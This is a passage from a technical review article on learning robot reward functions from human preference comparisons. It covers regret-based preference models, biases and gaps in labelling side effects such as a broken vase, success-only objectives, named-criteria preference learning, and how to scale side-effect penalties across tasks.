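The last column converts each loss into a geometric average probability. Regret predicted choices better than partial return did, but neither model came close to predicting them reliably, partly because the researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree. This choice makes the comparison between the models sharper, but the figures don't show how predictable people are on ordinary pairs. Allowing for judges who sometimes answer at random, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved neither model.

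The model with three adjustable weights is the most informative about side effects. Its weights, which are fitted to the data, measure how much people care about the reward within the clip, the prospects at its end and the prospects at its start. With the weight on the reward within the clip set to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the final prospects and 0.53 for the starting prospects. These judges therefore cared almost as much about where the van was heading as about what had already happened to it. If people judge robots in the same way, a program can still learn something about the vase from a clip that stops just before the vase breaks, provided that the program allows for judges who look ahead.

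The regret model also did better when labels were scarce. When the researchers split the data into sets of roughly 20 to 90 choices, rewards fitted under the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often. With larger sets, both models produced near-optimal driving, and the regret model usually did slightly better. But it requires more computation, because V depends on the reward and a program would have to recompute the best possible behaviour each time it adjusted the reward. Knox and colleagues approximated V with a set of policies prepared in advance, which was feasible for a van on a grid but would be much harder for a robot arm in a kitchen.

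The study tested real people's comparisons, but the researchers had told them what everything was worth. It therefore shows how people turn known values into choices, but not whether they would notice a cracked vase without prompting or how much they would mind it.

Of the 85 people who passed the comprehension test, 35 at least once chose a clip with a sheep collision over one without. Knox and colleagues took this as a sign of inattention or confusion and dropped all the answers from those 35 people. That was reasonable in a game where everyone had learned that a collision loses 50 points. In a home, it is harder to tell from a single answer whether someone who picks the clip with the broken vase made a mistake or cares little about vases. Removing everyone who ever made such a choice would make people look more unanimous about damage than they are.

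### Can the question change the answer?

Researchers can also try to make people answer the way a model assumes, instead of finding the model that fits people best. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (updated April 2026; RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used the same delivery game and again taught participants the point values first, so they were trying to change how people used those values, not the values themselves.

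One experiment displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. This would not be possible with a real robot, because the numbers come from the reward that the program is trying to learn. Another experiment used practice and corrections to train people to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it. In a variant, people learned the rule in the delivery game and then applied it in a space game with different values. The easiest change to make was to the wording of the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

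The table shows how often people's answers matched the rule that the researchers wanted them to follow.

| Change | Target rule | Judges (changed / control) | Match in control group | Match after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers displayed | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
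| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Question, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

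Showing people the numbers had a large effect for both rules, and so did training them to use partial return. Training for regret raised agreement by about seven points in the original game but had no effect in the new one. Participants trained on regret found it harder to stay focused in that experiment, and the researchers suspect that learning the rule and then a second game tired them. Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by about ten points, but asking about decision-making did not measurably raise agreement with regret.

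Regret may have had less room to improve because the control groups' answers, given with the neutral question and no special training, already matched it more often than partial return in every experiment that compared the two. People trained to use regret also agreed with their rule more, with an average rating of 6.3 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for those trained to use partial return.

The training results partly show that people can follow instructions, because the trained groups also saw a question that named the quantity to compare, such as which path had the highest "score so far". The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the question. Most groups were also small. The main significance tests treated answers as independent, although about 500 answers came from only ten people, and one person's answers tend to be similar. The test with unpredictable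 events is especially hard to interpret because a question meant to favour change in expected return shifted answers significantly towards regret instead.

People trained to use partial return followed it closely, but rewards learned from their answers often led to poor driving, which the researchers attribute to information that partial return leaves out. Rewording the question did help in the game without chance, where both new questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral one. This conclusion is based on comparing performance curves, not on a significance test.

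For the mug robot, asking the owner which clip had better immediate outcomes could push them towards clip A, where the vase hasn't broken yet but is about to. A question about decision-making seems safer, although the study gives little reason to expect it to work better than a neutral question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test robots, but they list them as a subject for future work.

Judges may also change their answers because they know a machine will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach a system the norms they wanted it to have. An owner who wants a careful robot might therefore punish a small scuff more harshly than she otherwise would. Her answers could be useful for training the robot, but they would overstate how much the scuff bothers her.

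### How much damage will people accept?

Asking people directly about damage avoids having to infer their attitudes from clips, but it measures something slightly different. A 2021 study with human subjects by Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein found that people were generally willing to make minor changes to their surroundings to reduce a system's side effects (cited in Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*).

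When people compare two attempts, they can't choose to change the room beforehand. The mug's owner might prefer to move the vase to a shelf before the robot starts, but she can only choose between a slow delivery and a broken vase. If she chooses the slow delivery, her label would suggest that she accepts the delay, even though moving the vase would have made it unnecessary. But being willing to move a vase doesn't show how much damage someone would tolerate if it stayed on the table.

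The 2022 paper gives the example of a robot that dirties a rug while pushing a box across it. If going around the rug takes ten times as long, the user may prefer some dirt. The example is plausible but isn't a measurement, and the paper gives no figure for how much delay people would accept to keep the rug clean. Comparisons that varied the delay and the dirt separately could provide an estimate.

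### What the labels leave out

Judges can't object to damage they don't see. In the delivery game they saw the whole map, so neither study shows what happens when an accident is out of view. No experiment appears to have hidden a breakage from judges and then measured what the reward model learns, but a small calculation shows how serious the problem could be.

Suppose judges prefer the intact vase 95 per cent of the time when the camera shows the breakage, as in the earlier mug example, and choose at random when it doesn't. If half the videos show the breakage, judges will pick the intact vase in 72.5 per cent of comparisons. The fitted gap between the two outcomes then falls from 2.94 to 0.97, even if the reward model receives data from another sensor that records exactly when the vase broke. The labels could be even more misleading if the attempts that break the vase are also faster. If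 judges who can't see the damage pick the faster attempt 80 per cent of the time, and only a quarter of the videos show the damage, judges will pick the broken vase in most comparisons and the robot would learn to break it.

More cameras would help with a vase but not with damage that appears later, such as water from the mug seeping into the table and warping it a week after the labelling. The regret model allows judges to take future harm into account, but only if they can foresee it. The people in the delivery game could foresee harm because they had just learned the rules, but an owner may not know what a little water will do to her table. In their 2022 work on learning side-effect penalties, Saisubramanian and colleagues consider only harm that appears immediately after the action. None of these studies tested whether judges anticipate slow physical damage.

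With near misses, such as the knife carried past someone's shoulder, the label depends on whether the judge considers the decision or only the result. The closest evidence comes from the version of the delivery game in which tunnels sent the van to a random exit. The control group's answers matched regret 66 per cent of the time and change in expected return 68 per cent of the time, so they don't show clearly whether people were judging the decision or the luck. People might also react much more strongly to a knife that could injure someone than to a tunnel that could lengthen a journey, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test anything like the knife.

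Serious accidents may also be too rare to appear in the labels. Suppose a robot breaks something in one attempt out of 200. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human labels for each robot task, and 700 randomly chosen pairs of attempts would include about seven with a breakage. A set of 100 pairs would have a 37 per cent chance of including none. But a robot with this failure rate that did 20 jobs a day would break something about every ten days.

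The study by Knox and colleagues shows how much a missing type of pair can matter. In the first round of data, both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before the game ended, so the labels contained little information about the penalty for each extra move. Rewards fitted to this data under partial return produced driving worse than random movement. The researchers then added pairs in which the clips ended at different times or only one clip reached an ending. With enough of the combined data, the same method produced near-optimal driving.

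They could design those extra pairs because they could list every possible three-move clip in the game, but nobody can list everything a robot might do in a kitchen. Engineers can stage accidents with cheap vases or in a simulator, but only the accidents they think of.

Fitting a single reward model to everyone's labels hides disagreement between judges. Suppose 60 per cent of a household's labels come from people who pick the intact vase 95 per cent of the time, and the rest come from people who want their coffee quickly and pick the intact vase only 20 per cent of the time. Overall, the household picks the intact vase in 65 per cent of comparisons, which gives a reward gap of 0.62. Separate models would give gaps of 2.94 for the first group and −1.39 for the second. The combined model describes neither group, and collecting more labels in the same proportions would only make its estimate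 more precise.

Knox and colleagues call it a "convenient-but-flawed assumption" that many people's preferences can simply be combined, and they leave open whose interests should count. Their data can't show how much people disagree about side effects, because every participant had learned the same penalty for hitting a sheep. A robot could keep a separate model for each person, but someone would still have to decide which model to follow when the robot carries a mug across a shared table.

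## What does a success-only objective leave out, and what does a generic preference add?

The scores fitted to the judges' labels for the mug robot rank outcome A (mug delivered, vase intact) first, C (mug not delivered, vase intact) second and B (mug delivered, vase broken) last. A success-only objective scores A and B equally and ranks both above C.

Engineers can adjust the definition of success, but two common adjustments don't reproduce the judges' ranking either.

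| Objective | Ranking of the three outcomes |
|---|---|
| Success only | A and B tie, then C |
| Success and speed, if the route through the vase is faster | B, A, C |
| Success, with a broken vase counted as a failure | A, then B and C tie |
| The judges' preferences | A, C, B |

Rewarding speed moves B to the top. Counting a broken vase as a failure improves the ranking by putting A alone at the top. But B and C then tie, so a robot that will fail anyway is not rewarded for sparing the vase.

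### The case for counting only success

Success labels are clear and easy to collect. A person watches one attempt and answers yes or no, without having to weigh time saved against damage such as a broken vase. In a simulator, a program can label the attempt by checking where the objects ended up.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has used such labels to train π∗0.6, a *vision-language-action model*. This is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, chose a reward that they could apply to essentially any task:

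- 0 at the last step, if the attempt succeeded
- −C at the last step, if it failed, where C is a large number
- −1 at every other step

A successful attempt therefore scores roughly minus the number of steps it takes. Suppose the mug robot takes one step per second and needs 35 seconds to go around the vase or 20 seconds to go through it. The careful attempt scores about −35 and the destructive one about −20.

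A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict this total from the robot's current observations. The program marks an action as good if the prediction afterwards, minus the time spent, is sufficiently better than the prediction before. If the value function predicts 28 more seconds at the start, heading straight for the vase counts as a gain of eight seconds and starting the detour as a loss of seven. The policy trains on all the recorded actions and their marks, and in use it is instructed to act as if every action were marked good.

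Using this approach, robots made espresso, folded many kinds of laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, the approach more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

Amin and colleagues included some side effects in their definition of success. An espresso attempt succeeded only if the robot finished within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee or dropping the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the grounds. For T-shirts and shorts, the robot had to fold one item and stack it in the top right corner of the table within 200 seconds. Side effects count under this objective only if someone thinks to name them, so a robot that folded and stacked a shirt in time would have succeeded even if it knocked a lamp off the table.

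As another safeguard, human operators could take over the controls during an attempt, and the program marked all their corrections as good. An operator who steered the arm away from a vase would have taught the policy something the success label left out. But Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over is disruptive and that even experts don't do it consistently.

### Shortcuts that still count as success

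A success-only objective is safest when the easiest way to succeed is also the one people want. In *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety* (2017), Levine and Dragan proposed testing robots on tasks where this isn't true. In one, a robot has to grasp a fragile object. In another, a mobile robot has to deliver a container of liquid, which is easier to carry if the robot empties it first. A check on the container's location would record a success even if the robot had emptied the liquid onto the floor, making the delivery useless.

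These experiments were only proposed, but they are still a good model for testing side effects, because a robot that has never had a harmful shortcut available can look as careful as one that has learned to avoid such shortcuts. For example, if the vase stands in a corner of the room, every objective in the table above produces the same behaviour.

### How often do people disagree with a success score?

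If people nearly always preferred the more successful attempt, there would be little reason to collect comparisons. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. Evaluators at seven academic institutions ran 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies on real robot arms. They chose the scene and the task, and they didn't know which policy was which. After watching both attempts, they rated each one's progress from 0 to 100, picked the one they preferred on whatever grounds they liked, and explained why.

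In 11 per cent of the comparisons (about 67), the evaluator's preference didn't match the progress scores. Either the two attempts had equal scores and the evaluator still preferred one, or the evaluator preferred the attempt with the lower score.

The seven published examples are mostly about how the robot did the task. One evaluator preferred a robot that moved a computer mouse on the first try to one that dropped it early and had to pick it up again. Another preferred a robot that returned to its starting pose after putting down a cup, because the other robot kept grabbing the cup. Other evaluators mentioned speed, decisiveness or a more natural place to put an object. None of the examples involves damage to something outside the task.

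The figure of 11 per cent therefore doesn't estimate how often side effects change people's minds. It could even understate how often preferences disagree with progress scores in general, because the same person gave both. A specially trained evaluator also tested each policy before it joined the pool, to keep out those that might damage the robot. The policies often failed at their tasks, too, which made progress the obvious thing to judge. Once two robots both deliver the mug every time, progress scores can't distinguish them, and people have to choose on other grounds.

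Atreya and colleagues also found that preferences ranked the seven policies accurately, but this result provides little evidence about side effects. They measured accuracy against a ranking by average progress scores, so the test measured how well preferences agreed with progress.

*RobotArena ∞* (2025) later took a similar approach with videos of simulated robots. Evaluators said which policy did better overall, then explained their choice in writing. Requiring an explanation made their answers more accurate. Such explanations could also show how often people mention damage without being prompted, which a preference alone doesn't show.

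### Comparing attempts on named criteria

An overall preference can reflect damage, speed and tidiness, but the label doesn't record which of them decided the choice. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead ask people to compare attempts separately on each criterion. A judge might say one mug delivery was faster and the other was more careful.

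The judges watch videos of two whole attempts side by side. For each criterion, they pick the better attempt or call the two equal. The program discards the label when they call them equal. In the least restricted version of the method, the judges also write the criteria.

One reward model then learns all the criteria. It takes the name of a criterion as text and gives the attempt a score on it:

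r(attempt, criterion) = g(o₁; criterion) + g(o₁, o₂; criterion) + … + g(o₁, …, o_T; criterion)

Here o₁ to o_T are the successive camera observations, and g is a network that also processes text. At each step, g receives everything up to that point, so it can respond to a change, such as a vase that was upright earlier and now lies on its side. The program fits the scores with the Bradley–Terry loss, one criterion at a time. Because the criteria are ordinary words, the model can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean nearly the same thing.

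The policy trains on all the recorded attempts, good and bad, with each attempt's scores written into its instruction. It doesn't maximise a weighted sum of the scores. For the shorts task, an instruction might read "fold the shorts", followed by a speed score of 1.2 and a damage score of −0.1, where 0 is the average for the recordings. After training, the user asks for high scores and the policy produces the kind of movement that went with them. The robot then makes new attempts, people compare those too, and the cycle repeats.

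Labelling each criterion separately avoids having to choose a weight for each one, but it loses some information. An overall choice shows whether the vase matters more to a judge than the delay, but the separate labels "A is more careful" and "B is faster" don't. If the robot can't be both fast and careful, someone still has to decide which to ask for.

### The real-robot experiments

Torne and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with two cameras. The robot had to lay a table with two plates, a cup and cutlery, transfer toast to a plate, fold a pair of shorts three times, and put a cube into one of three bowls.

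The method was compared with two baselines that used one overall preference label per video pair. One had the same number of pairs as the method, and the other had many more, to roughly match its total number of labels. The exception was folding shorts, where matching the total would have taken too long.

| Task | Pairs judged on named criteria | Criteria | Labels in the larger overall-preference set |
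|---|---|---|---|
| Lay a table | 325 | 5 | 1,625 |
| Plate toast | 295 | 5 | 1,492 |
| Fold shorts | 239 | 10 | 1,336 |
| Cube into bowl | 250 | 3 | 800 |

Two other policies used no preferences. One imitated the original demonstrations, which varied in quality. The other imitated the same demonstrations plus the robot's own successful attempts, so it represents the success-only approach. Each policy made 20 attempts at each task. The table shows the share that succeeded.

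| Policy | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Imitation with added successes | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Overall preference, same pairs | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Overall preference, more labels | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Named criteria | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The standard error of each average is 0.04, so the overall preference did no better than the success-only approach. The named criteria did about twice as well as either. Extra labels made almost no difference to the overall preference, so the advantage of the named criteria doesn't come simply from having more data.

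The cube task exaggerates that advantage a little. Torne and colleagues designed it to test whether a user can tell the trained policy which of the three bowls to aim for. A policy that can't take such a request will find the right bowl about a third of the time by chance. Without the cube task, the averages are 0.73 for the named criteria, 0.40 for imitation with added successes and 0.39 for the better of the two overall-preference policies. The gap shrinks from 38 points to 33, which is still large.

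The toast task shows how an overall preference can hide which faults people mind. In some attempts, the robot picked up the toast with its gripper instead of the spatula, which the judges considered unhygienic. In others, it used the spatula but dropped the toast. Suppose 20 judges compare an unhygienic attempt with one where the robot drops the toast, and they split ten to ten. The fitted gap is zero, which doesn't show whether people mind either fault. If the same judges answer separately about hygiene and about dropping, they may be almost unanimous on both.

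Torne and colleagues found a different problem with success labels when the robot laid the table. Rewarding only perfect attempts gave it too little to learn from, but rewarding imperfect ones could reinforce bad habits. The policies trained on success labels learned to put things in the right places but often dropped the plates instead of setting them down.

### Why an overall preference helped in simulation

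In a simulated task, the robot had to put a piece of bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping them. Torne and colleagues also tested their own version of the success-and-time method from π∗0.6 on this task. Their table of real-robot results does not include that version.

| Policy | Success in the simulated task |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.04 |
| Imitation with added successes | 0.09 |
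| Success and time | 0.17 |
| Overall preference, same pairs | 0.73 |
| Overall preference, more labels | 0.79 |
| Named criteria | 0.84 |

Here, an overall preference was far better than success and time and almost as good as the named criteria. The standard errors for the last two rows are 0.06 and 0.09, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

One likely reason is that the simulated task had a clear goal. Every criterion the judges considered (the order, the two placements and the two possible drops) was also part of the definition of success, so a judge asked which attempt was better overall could prefer the one that came closer to that goal. On the real robot, a judge had to decide whether touching the toast was worse than dropping it, and the instructions didn't settle the question.

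Successes were also rare in the simulated recordings. If only 4 per cent of attempts succeed, a success label carries about a quarter of a bit of information on average, while a comparison can carry up to one bit. A comparison can still show that one failure came closer to success than another. On the real robot, imitation alone succeeded in 31 per cent of attempts, so success labels were more informative.

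The inputs also differed, with the simulated reward model receiving the objects' exact positions and the real one working from small images. No experiment separated these explanations, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

How a policy uses its scores can matter as much as the labels, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.17 also isn't purely a difference between preferences and success. Torne and colleagues tried another policy that used the scores from the named criteria but gave more weight to high-scoring attempts during imitation, and it reached only 0.18. The overall-preference policy received one score for the whole attempt, while the success-and-time policy received a new score at every step. A cleaner comparison would have given the policy a success label for the whole attempt, in the same way as the preference score.

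Even the overall-preference policy sometimes dropped objects from too high up, which would matter in a home. In these failed attempts, it had often arranged the objects correctly, and the drop counted against it only because the task's definition of success ruled out dropping.

A second simulated task tested whether a policy could combine good qualities from different recordings. The robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but all the fast recordings used the left-hand peg. The policy with named criteria succeeded every time and took about 253 time steps, compared with more than 390 for the overall-preference policies. A household robot might similarly learn care from slow attempts and speed from careless ones, although speed and care often conflict, unlike speed and the choice of peg.

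### What the judges named and what counted as success

Judges in the toast task wrote their own criteria, using 41 different labels. Many were synonyms, and Torne and colleagues sorted them into six topics. Plating quality, hygiene and speed each came up more than 280 times in 295 comparisons, so the judges seem to have applied much the same criteria to nearly every pair. The policy used five criteria: speed, smoothness, hygiene, plating quality and whether the robot damaged the toast.

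Open criteria can add considerations such as hygiene. A designer writing a success test for moving toast onto a plate might well check only where the toast ends up.

In the other three real-robot tasks, however, the researchers chose the criteria in advance. For the shorts task, they included damage to the environment, so the judges didn't have to think of it. The description of the table task also mentions carefulness and damage, but the sample instruction for the trained policy lists only the placement of the four kinds of item and the formality of the setting. If the experiment used that instruction, any improvement in care must have come indirectly, for example because judges gave a dropped plate a low mark for placement.

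It's also unclear how much the success rates measure side effects. The description of the simulated task rules out dropping, but those for the real tasks don't state how much damage or carelessness would make a completed attempt count as a failure. The standard errors reported for the table task are too small for 20 pass-or-fail attempts, which suggests that partly laid tables earned partial credit. Torne and colleagues describe dropped plates but don't report how many each policy dropped. The results therefore show that naming criteria helped robots complete these tasks, but the evidence that it made them more careful is only anecdotal.

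The reward model might have missed small accidents anyway. It received only one frame in every 10 to 60, depending on the task, at 128 by 128 pixels. A shattered plate would probably be visible, but a hairline crack or a brief knock might not be.

Naming criteria also affects how many accidents the judges see. The judge watched the videos once and answered several questions, so each label took less time than an overall preference, a speed-up that Torne and colleagues measured at about 1.85 times. But with five labels, each pair takes about 2.7 times as long as it would with one overall label. In the same time, a judge would see fewer than half as many pairs, and so fewer of the rare ones in which something breaks. When neither attempt causes damage, she will probably call them equal on damage, and the program will discard that label.

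The experiments didn't test whether the learned preferences transfer. Object positions changed from one attempt to the next, but the researchers didn't apply a reward model fitted in one setting to a new room, task or robot. They also don't report how many people gave the labels, so we can't tell from the study whether one person's idea of careful handling would suit another.

### Two meanings of "generic"

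People may call a preference generic because it answers an open question, such as "which is better overall?", or because it applies to any task. A dislike of broken vases is generic in the second sense, since it holds whether the robot is fetching a mug or folding shorts.

Asking judges which attempt they prefer overall doesn't guarantee a preference that applies to every task. If they compare only mug deliveries, a reward model fitted to their choices may combine the state of the vase with the position of the mug and the speed of the arm, and most of that is useless for folding shorts. A narrower question, such as which attempt did less damage to the surroundings, could produce a score that remains useful in many tasks.

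Even this preference has exceptions. A robot that makes an omelette has to break eggs, and one that opens a parcel has to cut the tape. This damage is part of the task, so it isn't a side effect. A damage score that applied to every task would have to distinguish between the two. Torne and colleagues collected damage labels for the shorts, but they didn't test whether a score learned from them could detect damage in another task.

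### Preference data without anyone's view of side effects

The labels "preferred" and "not preferred" don't record the reason for the preference, so a program can fit a Bradley–Terry model to the labelled pairs even if nobody considered side effects.

Under one prompt in *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a judge compares two videos of a robot and picks the one that "shows better task completion", or calls a tie only if both show the same level of completion. The judge would have to call outcomes A and B a tie, because the mug arrives in both. *Event2Reward* (2026) tests how well a model predicts preferences on 433 pairs of a successful and a failed attempt at the same task. A model could get all of these right without ever distinguishing a careful success from a destructive one. Both approaches suit their purpose of measuring progress, but high accuracy on such pairs isn't evidence that a model has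 learned which side effects people mind.

Programs can also rank attempts using cost functions that someone has chosen. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) did this with OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. It still shows clearly how much the choice of cost functions can matter, although its robot results are now dated. Torne and colleagues started from a newer model and used human judges.

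A vision-language model first splits a task into stages, and a second model, GPT-4o, writes a cost function for each stage. The program then scores every attempt:

score = 0.01 × log-likelihood + 0.01 × cost term + 2 × success

The log-likelihood measures how probable the robot's movements were under its own policy. The cost term is 1 if all the costs are zero and shrinks towards zero as they grow. Success is 1 or 0. For each task, the robot makes five attempts, and the program, rather than a person, labels the highest-scoring one as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. The policy then trains directly on these pairs, with no separate reward model.

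The researchers produced three versions by emphasising different costs. The table gives collision and success rates in per cent.

| Version | Collisions, real robot | Success, real robot | Collisions, simulation | Success, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.33 | 34.61 | 66.50 | 27.50 |
| Safety | 29.84 | 54.31 | 46.00 | 37.00 |
| Task completion | 38.60 | 58.46 | 59.50 | 42.50 |
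| Efficiency | 58.45 | 51.67 | 57.50 | 38.50 |

On the real robot, the efficiency version collided almost twice as often as the safety version, although both were trained on what Zhang and colleagues call preferences. The version trained only to complete the task also collided less than the original policy, perhaps because a more skilled robot bumps into fewer things. Emphasising safety reduced collisions further, but it lowered the success rate by about four points on the real robot and by more than five in simulation.

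One example resembles the shortcuts that Levine and Dragan proposed to test. The robot had to move a white box into a black pot past an obstacle between them. The task-completion version delivered the box but hit the obstacle, while the safety version went around it.

The safety version still doesn't rank outcomes as the judges of the mug robot did. With the published weights, success adds 2 to the score, while the cost term adds at most 0.01 if no cost is negative. Delivering the mug and breaking the vase would therefore normally rank above leaving both alone. Zhang and colleagues state that the three terms contribute comparably, and the safety version did collide less, so the program may have scaled the terms differently from the published formula.

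The published cost function for safety is also narrow. While the robot carries an object, the cost rises when the gripper comes within 0.1 (presumably metres) of an obstacle. The function doesn't account for the robot's elbow or the object in its gripper, or distinguish a sponge from a vase. It can teach the robot to keep its distance, but that distance is a language model's guess at what people want, made without asking them.

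## Can side effects be learned separately from the task?

GRAPE's safety version kept its distance from obstacles because a language model had written a penalty for being near them into the score. A program could instead learn the penalty from people's judgements and store it separately from the task score, so that engineers could keep it when the task changes. Amodei and colleagues proposed this in 2016. They called the separate penalty for side effects a learned *impact regulariser*, which a program would learn by training over many tasks.

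Amodei and colleagues reasoned that side effects may be more alike from one task to the next than goals are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should probably avoid knocking over furniture, and even a factory control robot would likely need to avoid knocking over very similar objects. If the task and the side effects have separate parameters, a designer can replace the task parameters and keep the side-effect ones. A penalty that has already produced safe behaviour on one task might also be easier to certify for the next. They proposed this as a research direction and ran no experiment.

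### What the proposal requires

Side effects can be learned separately from the task only if people mind the same effects in every task. People would mind a broken lamp in any task, but changing the colour of a wall is the goal when a robot is painting and a side effect when it is cleaning. A shared penalty therefore needs some input that marks which changes the current task requires.

The penalty also has to use measurements that are available in the new task. A penalty fitted to the position of one vase on one table can't score the robot's effect on a lamp in the hall.

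Side effects can be learned separately from the task only if the two vary separately in the labelled comparisons. Suppose judges only compared careful mug deliveries with attempts that both broke the vase and failed to deliver. These outcomes differ by 4.33 in the scores fitted earlier. Attributing the whole difference to the vase would fit such labels exactly as well as attributing it all to the mug. *OSIL* (2026) learns a separate cost by estimating how likely each moment is to come from a recording that people did not prefer. If people had rejected some of those recordings because the mug never arrived, the cost would include failure as well as breakage.

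Training over several tasks can help here, because the goal changes while the vase stays the same. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) did this with expert demonstrations instead of comparisons. The method is given the reward for each task and trains one policy per task to maximise it, while searching for a single constraint that all the policies must obey. With only one task, a constraint that forbids everything except the expert's route would explain the expert's behaviour perfectly but be useless. Demonstrations of several tasks show a wider range of acceptable behaviour, which rules out many such constraints, and the method found constraints that would be hard to learn from a single task.

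### The problem of scale

For the mug robot, the labels do separate the two parts, because outcomes A and B differ only in the vase and outcomes A and C only in the mug:

score = 1.39 × (mug delivered) − 2.94 × (vase broken)

Now suppose the robot gets a new task, fetching a newspaper, and its engineer sets a reward of 10 for success. If only success counts, a reward of 1 or 1,000 would lead to the same best policy. The size of the reward starts to matter when the engineer subtracts a penalty from it.

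| Outcome | Mug task | Newspaper, penalty 2.94 | Newspaper, penalty 21.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, vase intact | 1.39 | 10 | 10 |
| No success, vase intact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success, vase broken | −1.56 | 7.06 | −11.2 |

With the old penalty of 2.94, the robot scores higher by breaking the vase than by leaving the newspaper where it is. It might break the vase even if there is a safe route. If the new reward also subtracts 0.3 per second and the safe route takes 15 seconds longer, the detour loses 4.5 points, while breaking the vase loses only 2.94.

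Keeping the ratio fixes this. In the mug task, the breakage penalty was 2.12 times the value of success (2.94 divided by 1.39), so a task worth 10 gets a penalty of 21.2. The robot then accepts the same risk as before: it tries for the newspaper only if the chance of breaking the vase is below 47 per cent. The judges' inattention also cancels out of the ratio if the same people judged both kinds of pair.

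### What the ratio assumes

Keeping the ratio assumes that the newspaper is worth as much to the owner as the mug was, which the engineer's 10 doesn't measure. Suppose the new task is straightening a cushion, which the owner values a tenth as much as a mug of coffee. A penalty of 21.2 would let the robot take a 47 per cent risk with the vase to straighten the cushion. The penalty would have to be about 212 to reflect what the owner wants.

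If the robot is fetching urgent medicine, a penalty of 21.2 is probably too high. A few new labels could settle this, with judges comparing "medicine delivered, vase broken" with "medicine not delivered, vase intact". If 18 of 20 picked the first, the fitted gap would be 2.20, which makes the medicine worth 2.94 + 2.20 = 5.14 on the scale of the mug task. For a task with a reward of 10, the penalty should then be 5.7. Only the value of the task has to be measured again, because the harm of breaking the vase is the same in all these cases.

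The ratio is also no more precise than the labels used to calculate it. If one more judge had picked the broken vase in the original comparisons, the ratio would have been 1.58 instead of 2.12, and the penalty for the newspaper task would have been about 16. It is similarly difficult to choose a fixed penalty that works across tasks. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tried several penalty weights on four grid-world tasks and found none that was clearly best.

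An engineer could avoid exchange rates by forbidding the side effect. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) argues that where safety is critical, a hard limit is more useful than a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. A limit also needs no rescaling when the task changes. But it would stop the robot from fetching the medicine if the only route endangered the vase, and a limit learned too broadly can prevent any useful work. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (February 2026) reports such a failure in a simulated pushing task. A policy trained without constraints had a safety cost of about 245. One method that learned constraints from demonstrations reduced this to 56, but its task reward fell to −9, so it effectively failed the task.

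Comparisons alone can't set a limit, because they show which of two attempts is worse but not whether either is acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) fits a separate cost function to pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry model. It therefore also uses labels that mark each attempt as safe or unsafe.

### Do the costs simply add up?

Subtracting a breakage penalty from a success value assumes that neither number depends on the other outcome. The original labels did not test this assumption. Under the formula, judges should pick outcome B 80 per cent of the time over the fourth outcome, in which the robot breaks the vase and doesn't deliver the mug, because delivering the mug still adds 1.39. But an owner whose vase has just been broken may not care whether the mug arrives. If judges split evenly on that pair, no fixed values for success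 and breakage would fit all their answers.

Some harms exist only in combination. In Amodei and colleagues' example, a robot carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Neither the water nor the electronics is a problem separately, so adding a penalty for one to a penalty for the other would misjudge most rooms. Simple sums are still common. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) adds a learned score for the user's preferences to a fixed penalty for any safety violation, such as a collision or a dropped object, so dropping a sponge is penalised as much as dropping a vase.

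Whether a reward adds its terms or multiplies them can matter a lot. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 to write a reward for a simulated two-legged walker. The simulator's own reward multiplies a posture score by a term that depends on speed. GPT-5's reward used the right quantities but added them, so a walker that stood still at the right height could collect half the available reward. Multiplying would not suit the mug robot, though. If its score multiplied delivery by whether the vase stayed intact, outcomes B and C would both get zero, and the robot would have no reason to avoid breaking the vase in an attempt that was going to fail.

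### Four ways to learn the missing part

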